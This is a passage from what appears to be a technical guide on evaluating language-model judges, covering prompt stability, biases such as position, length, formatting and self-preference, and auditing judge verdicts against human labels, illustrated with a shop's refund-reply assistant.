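Five candidates make ten pairwise comparisons, so at least one may well reach p = 0.05 by chance. A correction such as Holm's deals with this by setting a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. The winner will also tend to look better on the development items than on new ones, especially after repeated rounds of selection. If no candidate clearly wins, the shop can choose the cheapest or the easiest to maintain.

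### Whether the most stable prompt is the best

A team without human labels risks choosing a worse prompt if it picks the one whose verdicts change least. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the reference answer, GPT-4o agreed less with humans but became slightly more consistent, making this the most consistent of those four prompts. When they removed the scoring criteria as well, its consistency was still 0.896, but its correlation with humans had fallen from 0.666 to 0.487.

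Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the parts of a rubric on which judges disagree makes it better. Five judges from three companies applied rubrics for summaries, medical conversations and chat. A language model then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human labels. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

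On the summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standards for improvement that the researchers had set in advance. On all three datasets, agreement with humans was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting random ones, though chance could explain this. The rewrites may have replaced each ambiguity with a reading that judges share but the human raters didn't intend.

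How stable a judge appears also depends on whether a team repeats the same prompt or rewords it. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of how much verdicts depend on the prompt's wording rose almost fivefold. At the high temperature, random variation had obscured the differences between prompts. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if tied votes counted as undecided and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled them, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

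Stability is still worth measuring, though it can't replace the human labels. A prompt that often gives different verdicts on the same input can't be very accurate on a single run, so a team can reasonably discard the least stable prompts, or use stability to choose between prompts with similar error rates.

### Averaging over several wordings

A team can vote or average over several equivalent wordings of a prompt instead of picking one, as Subasic and colleagues propose. Most of the evidence for averaging comes from varying something other than the wording. When Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five scores from the same prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.666, compared with 0.635 for a single score at temperature zero. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three judge models and reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%.

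Feng and colleagues tested votes that combine wordings. Each vote used two wordings and showed the two responses in both orders with each, for four calls. On 120 new items, a single call was about 2.5 points more accurate than the vote, averaged across eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. The vote did worse under the rule that left ties undecided, because a judge that favours the first response will often split its votes 2–2. An odd number of pointwise verdicts avoids such ties.

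Voting can't correct mistakes that the judges share, and these may be common. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when a classifier called Jev was confident and wrong, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. One model's answers to differently worded prompts probably have even more of their errors in common than different models' answers do.

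The shop could gain only a little from a vote over several wordings. Its earlier change of wording altered about 12 of 200 verdicts beyond what noise would explain, so a vote over three such wordings would probably change only a few per cent of verdicts, at three times the cost. The wordings must also enforce the same standard, because a majority vote over a strict, a normal and a lenient rubric would usually return the normal rubric's verdict. The simplest way to decide is to compare the three-way vote with the best single prompt on the same development replies. Even if the vote doesn't win, the replies where the wordings disagree are good ones to send to a person.

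## Bias: features that should not count, and how to test for them

Suppose the shop's assistant starts using bold headings and bullet points in its replies, and the judge's pass rate rises from 84% to 88%. The new layout may have led the assistant to include more of the policy, in which case the judge is right to pass more replies. Or the replies may be no more accurate than before, and the judge may favour bullet points. Bias means that a feature that should not count shifts verdicts in one direction while quality stays the same, so only the second case is bias.

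*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged quality, which is an error but not a bias. Run-to-run noise isn't bias either, because it has no direction.

The rubric decides which features should count. The shop's excludes length, but a rubric for text messages might reasonably reward brevity.

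### The controlled-pair test

To test for a bias, a team compares two versions of the same output that differ in one feature. For formatting, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. Take 50 replies and make a plain and a formatted version of each.
2. Have someone who knows the policy confirm that both versions say the same thing about refunds.
3. Show each pair to the judge in both orders, and allow it to answer "tie".
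4. Send some of the prompts again unchanged, to measure noise.
5. Compute the signed preference, b = P(prefers formatted) − P(prefers plain).

The score b runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge should score about zero. If 60 of the 100 verdicts favour the formatted version, 25 favour the plain one and 15 are ties, b is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The margin of error is about 0.17 if the two verdicts on each pair are independent and up to 0.24 if they are not, so this judge clearly favours formatting.

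The shop's own judge grades one reply at a time, so it should also grade the two versions separately. Suppose formatting 200 replies turns 12 fails into passes and 3 passes into fails. The pass rate rises by 4.5 percentage points, and noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. The sample needs plenty of wrong replies, because a feature the judge rewards can't raise the verdict on a reply that already passes.

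The same problem arises in pairwise tests. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that a bias toward a feature causes errors when the worse answer has it, while a bias against the feature causes errors when the better answer has it. They tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the median decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. A test that added citations only to worse answers would have shown the gain in accuracy without revealing the bias behind it.

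A control edit helps show why a verdict changed. Lukassen and colleagues added notes about an assistant's supposed identity, such as female or refugee, and these changed about 3 in 100 of the median decision model's verdicts, beyond what chance would explain. But a note that said "software engineer" changed about 4 in 100, so the models were probably reacting to the presence of a note rather than to the identity.

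### Soumik's controlled pairs

Soumik used this kind of test on five judges, with 375 pairs covering position, length, formatting and the model that wrote the answer. The table gives the results for length and formatting with a minimal judge prompt, and includes a small human check on formatting.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer (b) | Preferred a complete answer to a cut one | Preference for formatted answer (b) | Chose formatted answer in human check |
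|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | | | | 57% |

### Position

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It affects only pairwise judging, so the shop would have to deal with it when comparing two versions of its assistant. Soumik tested for it by showing the judge the same answer twice. No judge's bias exceeded 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models.

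Other recent work finds much more position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries often changed which one they picked.

| Study | What the judges compared | Effect of order |
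|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Two identical answers | Bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges |
| Lukassen and colleagues | A preferred and a rejected answer to a user's question | At most 6 in 100 verdicts changed beyond chance for five judges from 2026, against 37 and 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Norman and colleagues | Answers from MT-Bench | First answer's share of wins differed from half by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
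| Zarei and colleagues | Two summaries of nearly equal length | 24% to 53% of pairs reversed |

The design of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. A judge can easily recognise two identical answers as a tie, and Soumik allowed ties. Soumik found more sensitivity to order on real answers. GPT-4o called 14 ties when it saw each of 400 MT-Bench pairs once, but there were 83 when Soumik ran both orders and recorded a tie wherever the verdicts differed. GPT-4o must therefore have changed its verdict between orders on at least 69 pairs, or about one in six, although some of those changes will have been noise.

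Position may also matter more in close calls. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on it when they can't tell which summary is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers some support. Its four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs when the verdict survived the swap, but on only 47–51%, about chance, when it didn't. When Ayyagari compared two models of clearly different quality, the same one won all ten reruns in either order. However, in Zarei and colleagues' study, the summary pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more alike than the rest, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. Their study therefore doesn't confirm the explanation, but it is still plausible because similarly worded summaries can differ in quality.

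Newer judges seem less affected. The 2026 judges in the table include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whereas Zarei and colleagues used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. But the judge's generation can't be the only factor, since GPT-4o had almost no position bias in one study and a large bias in another. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the difference in the pairs seems a more likely cause.

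Even the direction of the bias depends on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked whichever summary was first on 52% of pairs and whichever was second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

GPT-4o-mini favoured different positions in different studies. Yagubyan found that it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it picked the second one in both orders 273 times and the first one in both orders 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the split on the same summaries was 794 to 1. A team therefore has to measure its judge's position bias with its own template rather than rely on a published figure.

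### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer or shorter answers when the extra words add nothing. Soumik used two sets of pairs to separate this from a reasonable preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer without adding facts. In another 25, a program cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that simply prefers longer answers would pick the longer one in both sets, while a judge that grades content would pick it only in the second.

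All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. The other two slightly favoured shorter answers, which Soumik presents as a difference between model families. But with 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 is only about one standard error from zero, so its preference for shorter answers isn't established. The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original.

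The newest judges appear to penalize padding instead. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of their 2026 judges turned against it often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Many readers would also mark down a padded answer, but the preference was a bias in this test because the judge prompt said to ignore length. Padding only the worse answers would not have revealed it.

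Length is harder to separate from merit in ordinary outputs. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. After the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57% of them. Length clearly contributed to the 74%, but a longer summary can also contain more of the important facts, so some of those wins may have been deserved.

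People often choose longer answers too. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the human voters in MT-Bench preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of the comparisons their benchmark could use. A judge that agrees with these votes could therefore still have a length bias.

### Formatting

Formatting bias was the largest bias in Soumik's tests. The formatting test used 50 pairs, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for one position can't explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, and only GPT-4o, at 0.10, was close to neutral.

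The preference for markdown was strongest in technical content. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every maths answer, but their scores for creative writing were 0.25 and 0.00. Headings and lists make some technical answers easier to read, so a judge might have good reason to prefer them.

Soumik and a second annotator checked this by choosing between the versions in 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose plain prose only 3% of the time. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, the annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, and Soumik knew the purpose of the test. But even a true human rate of 70% would be well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini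 models.

Tone can have a similar effect. Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language-model judges also showed a bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not be the only cause. A support assistant apologises a lot, so the shop should include in its own test a pair of answers, one with an apology and one without.

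### Self-preference and author labels

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own outputs, or those of closely related models, higher than they deserve. This is hard to measure because a strong model may both write better answers and recognise quality better. Soumik collected 100 extra pairs to test for this but didn't report the results in the paper.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, prevented models from recognising their own prose by having them all choose from the same ready-made sentences. Ten models picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, 30 times each. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

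Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. The study provides good evidence that raw comparisons exaggerate self-preference, but it can't show that judges treat their own prose fairly, because they had no prose of their own to recognise.

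Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's. The true author made no detectable difference. Six judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

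The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by about 0.2 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. These shifts are small, but the labels contain no information about quality, so a team loses nothing by removing them. They may appear unintentionally, for instance when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation.

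To check for self-preference, the shop could have people label replies from two assistants, one built on the judge's model and one on a competitor's. Suppose people pass 80% of each, while the judge passes 88% of its own model's replies and 83% of the other's. The five-point gap may be self-preference. If a judge from a third company shows the same gap, the cause is more likely a feature of the replies, such as formatting.

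### How often a bias overturns a correct verdict

A signed preference on equally good answers doesn't reveal how often a bias would make a judge choose a worse one. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built, measures this for 12 types of bias and 18 judges. The researchers started with pairs of responses that people had ranked. For most biases involving style, a model rewrote each pair so that the worse response gained the feature and the better one lost it. The score is the bias sensitivity rate:

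BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong / all verdicts correct before the change

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

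Prometheus and the other models trained specifically to judge were more susceptible than the leading general models. Accuracy on unaltered pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models, which give each response a numerical score, were both about 83% accurate, but one had a BSR of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

BSR counts some noise as bias because the researchers didn't subtract the flips that a rerun alone would cause. Counting flips in both directions gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from correct to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to correct, so accuracy fell by only about two percentage points over 4,504 items. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by about 22 points.

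The benchmark probably also misses some bias. Its position test moves the better response from first place to second, so BSR can detect a preference for the first answer but not for the second. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard rewritten pairs in which the better response no longer seemed better. This filter would also have removed pairs in which the added feature skewed Gemini's judgment, and Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a strong preference for markdown. The remaining pairs may therefore be less misleading than the discarded ones.

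### Remedies in the prompt and the procedure

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the minimal baseline, swapping the order, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, and votes within one model or across several. The table shows agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs for the strategies the paper reports most fully. The combined strategy puts the rubric and reasoning in one prompt, runs it in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

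| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5) remain statistically significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but Llama's gain (4.5) does not. Claude's gain from reasoning alone is significant under one test but not another, which may be why the paper is inconsistent about whether two or three gains are significant. Gemini Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement of all and cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude with the same strategy.

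The combined strategy increased some biases even as it raised agreement with human votes. Claude's formatting bias went from 0.68 to 0.73 and GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.28. Some of the gains in agreement probably come from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but most judges called very few at baseline, so a procedure that produces more ties will match more human votes. Claude called fewer ties under the combined strategy, so its gain must have come from something else.

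LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, so every tie is wrong. Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differed lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11 points. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

Order swapping is still the best remedy for position bias if a team only wants to know which of two systems is better overall. The verdict from each order can count as half a vote, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives both systems the same score. For individual verdicts, sending pairs to a person when the two orders disagree is more useful than recording them as ties.

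Allowing ties doesn't by itself make a judge consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to their basic prompt, inconsistency between the two orders rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout, often because the judge chose a winner in one order and "equal" in the other. In a version where the judge assessed four criteria separately, combining this option with a written analysis before the verdict reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But this was largely because the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether those ties were right.

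Formatting is easier to deal with. A script can strip headings, bold text and bullets from every reply before judging, at almost no cost. Soumik recommends this but didn't test it. The shop can do it safely because its rubric ignores formatting. A product team that cares about readability should grade readability separately, on the original replies. Length is harder to standardise. Zarei and colleagues asked models to revise each summary until it reached a target word count, but a revision may also change the content. For refund replies, where each sentence may matter, it's better to leave the length alone and measure the length bias.

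Telling the judge to ignore a feature is easy but isn't reliable. Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' tests told the judge to ignore order, length and the names of the assistants. All eight decision models still had a position bias, and all five 2026 language-model judges still penalised padding. The researchers didn't run the same prompts without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. The shop can keep the line about tone, length and formatting in its rubric, but should test whether the judge follows it.

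### Judges from other families, and panels

Using a judge from a different model family than the assistant is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it won't necessarily help with other biases. The four judges that strongly favoured markdown came from three different companies, so switching between them would have made little difference.

Panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted this into an effective number of votes:

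n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were independent (φ = 0), and as one vote if they all made the same errors (φ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges provide 1.96, and at this correlation no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite this result to support clustering their judges by company.

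The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy expected with independent errors.

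Panels can still be useful despite these results. Kohli used human labels to identify the best judge, and a team may not have those labels. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. The items were also ones on which people often disagree. Errors may be less correlated on a clearer task, such as checking a refund policy, though a pairwise test with less ambiguous answers gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

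With human labels on a few hundred replies, the shop can find out which judge is best for its task and use that one alone. If it runs a second judge, a person should check the replies on which the two disagree and a sample of those on which they agree.

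## Auditing the judge against human labels

Suppose the shop's assistant often tells customers they have 30 days "from purchase", while the policy counts from delivery. A judge that treats the two as the same will pass these replies every time, whatever their layout. Reruns and formatting tests compare the judge only with itself, so they miss this mistake, which a human audit can catch by comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from people who know the policy.

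### Who labels, and what they see

Labellers need to know the subject well enough to spot a wrong answer. For refunds, that means someone who handles returns and has the current policy open, since a person working from memory may apply last year's rule. Medical audits use doctors. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians in China checked an automated grader on 159 items, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. None of them had helped to develop the rubrics, which is sensible because someone who wrote a rubric knows what they meant and may not notice what it leaves out.

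The physicians also couldn't see each other's judgments or the grader's. A labeller who sees "PASS" next to a reply, perhaps with a plausible reason, will probably agree with it more often than one who doesn't. Measured agreement would then rise even though the judge was no better. Labellers should see exactly what the judge is given: the rubric, the policy, the question and the reply.

At least two people should label some of the same items, because you can't measure disagreement from a single set of labels. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and had two physicians independently judge whether each response met the criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that both labelled (kappa 0.51). About one label in four was therefore open to challenge, which would have gone unnoticed with only one physician per response. The shop's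 replies are short enough for two colleagues to label all 200. If labelling is expensive, 50 to 100 shared items is a reasonable minimum.

A team should report how often the labellers agreed before they discussed anything, and then settle the disagreements, as a group in Japan that included physicians did. It helps to record why two people disagreed. If one of them overlooked a sentence, the label needs correcting, but if they read the rubric differently, the rubric needs another rule, which both the people and the judge should then apply. Labelling is a good way to find such gaps. Hisada and colleagues' reviewers asked for changes to 65 of 1,020 criteria while grading, often because a criterion combined several requirements or duplicated another.

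### Which replies to label

The audit should use replies to real customers, drawn at random from the period the score will describe. Failures that staff invent for a test are probably more obvious than the ones the assistant produces. The audit should also exclude any replies used to choose the prompt.

A random sample contains few failures if the assistant is good. To find more, the shop can add replies from a group where it expects failures, such as answers to questions about sale items. Suppose the assistant sends 4,000 replies in a week and the shop labels 400 of them.

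| | Sale items | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that week | 800 | 3,200 |
| Replies labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each labelled reply | 4 | 16 |
| Humans fail | 120 | 20 |
| Of these, the judge also fails | 60 | 15 |

The weight is the number of replies that each labelled one stands for. Without weights, the true negative rate would be 75 / 140 = 0.54. With them, it is

(60 × 4 + 15 × 16) / (120 × 4 + 20 × 16) = 480 / 800 = 0.60

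The human pass rate changes even more, from 65% without weights to 80% with them.

The shop has 140 failures, compared with about 80 in a random sample of 400, but the extra failures make the margin of error for the overall estimate only about a tenth smaller. This is because the estimate depends heavily on the 20 failures with a weight of 16. The main benefit is a good estimate for sale items alone, where the judge misses half of the wrong replies.

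The audit needs wrong replies that the judge missed as well as those it caught, so taking the extra replies only from those the judge failed is not enough, even though most of them really are wrong. If half of the 400 labels went to replies the judge had failed and the team did not weight the results, the estimated true negative rate would be about 0.89 instead of 0.60. Every group also needs some labels, because weighting cannot correct for a group with none.

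### When most outputs are good

As the share of good outputs rises, overall agreement becomes a worse measure of a judge's ability to find bad ones. For example, in *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found only 453 of the 5,973 items invalid.

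Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly these two rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, with a true negative rate of 53.5%, but it rejected more valid feedback than any other judge, with a true positive rate of 83.8%. Its overall accuracy works out to about 81%, so a team that chose its judge by accuracy would have passed over the best one at catching errors.

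The judges also tended to miss the same mistakes. The 14 judges unanimously accepted about a quarter of the invalid items and unanimously rejected only 2%. A majority vote therefore didn't help, and its true negative rate was just 19.2%. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and kept the true positive rate at 95.5%. Its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels.

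The other remedy uses human labels to estimate each judge's two error rates, then uses those rates to correct the estimated share of valid feedback. When five of the six labelled models were used for calibration, the estimate for the remaining one was off by at most 1.2 points. This helps a team that wants an accurate overall share, but it doesn't identify which items are invalid.

The study covers a single task, and its judges are now old. The prompt may also have made the judges more lenient, since the only verdict in its worked example is "valid". Still, leniency is worth checking for in any audit, because Thakur and colleagues' judges had similar trouble with incomplete answers and the shop's judge misses 40% of wrong replies.

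Some audits replace accuracy with macro F1, which gives good and bad outputs equal weight. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, adopts it because accuracy can mislead when most criteria have the same verdict. For each verdict, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items that both the judge and the humans gave that verdict, FP those that only the judge gave it, and FN those that only the humans gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. The shop's judge has an F1 of 0.93 for passes and 0.67 for fails, so its macro F1 is 0.80. A judge that always passes gets 0.89 and 0, for an average of 0.44. This separates the two judges much better than their agreement of 0.88 and 0.80 did. But macro F1 doesn't indicate whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so a team should report the true positive and true negative rates as well.

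### How much 40 failures can establish

The shop's true negative rate of 0.60 comes from 24 catches among only 40 wrong replies. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives a range for the true value:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.60, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 0.45 to 0.74. The judge may miss anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of all wrong replies. The true positive rate has a much narrower range, 0.90 to 0.97, because it comes from 160 replies.

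To estimate the true negative rate to within ten points, the shop would need about 92 wrong replies, which means labelling about 460 replies at random. To get within five points, it would need to label about 1,850. If the shop only wants to know whether the judge is too lenient, it could stop labelling much sooner, because even at the top of the current range the judge passes a quarter of wrong replies. The uncertainty matters more if the shop uses the true negative rate to correct its reported pass rate.

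### The HealthBench grader

One of the largest published audits concerns OpenAI's HealthBench, which used GPT-4.1 to decide whether responses met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on 29,511 cases covering 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases had exactly two labels.

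GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B. Gemma scored 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705), while physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues.

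These results are less reassuring about a grader's ability to find faults. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had two labels, both physicians would say "not met" on about 12% of cases. A second physician would then agree with a "not met" label only about half the time (0.1175 / 0.23 = 51%), compared with 85% for a "met" label. A grader that matches physicians may still be unreliable at identifying which responses fall short, because physicians often disagree about that themselves.

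Better information might reduce some of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Most of the variation was specific to the case or random, and the data can't separate the two because no physician labelled the same case twice.

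### The argument for replacing people

Results like these support a common argument for letting a judge take over from people. In full, it runs:

1. The judge agrees with qualified people at least as often as they agree with each other.
2. A judge that agrees this often makes mistakes no worse than theirs.
3. The people's labels are a sound standard.
4. Each item has one correct verdict.
5. The judge will do as well on the items it grades next as it did in the audit.
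6. The judge can therefore replace the people.

Comparing two averages isn't enough to establish that a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test that needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items. It sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person better matches the others. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that person if the data show that

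ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The researchers set it at 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They repeat the comparison for each person, correct for the number of tests, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

Six models took this test on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to agree with humans more often than humans agreed with each other. The MT-Bench test used only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, which leaves too much uncertainty to conclude that the models were worse than people there.

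The allowance can also be too generous when failures are rare. Suppose three of the shop's colleagues label 100 replies and agree on every one, passing 90 and failing 10. A judge that passes every reply has a ρ_f of 0.90 and a ρ_h of 1. The gap of 0.10 is well inside the allowance for experts, so this useless judge would count as beating all three people. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified test for unbalanced labels, and a team with few failures should use it.

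*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the trio falls too far. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and by default allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. In the example above, the judge that passes everything would lower alpha from 1 to 0.47, so it would clearly fail.

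With step-by-step prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95, although some of that increase may come from giving each judge several attempts. Results varied widely by dataset, from a set of restaurant reviews on which every judge passed to a set about persuasion on which none did. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Random labels could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so a pass means little if people barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

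*An evidence-traceable benchmark* uses a weaker acceptance rule, accepting its grader if the 95% interval for the grader's macro F1 includes the physicians' average. Smaller samples have wider intervals, so a team could meet this condition more easily by labelling fewer items.

### Equal agreement, different mistakes

Two graders can agree with a set of labels equally often but differ in which kind of mistake they make more often. The shop's judge agrees with 88% of the labels, passing 16 wrong replies and failing 8 correct ones. A new colleague with the same agreement might pass only 8 wrong replies but fail 16 correct ones.

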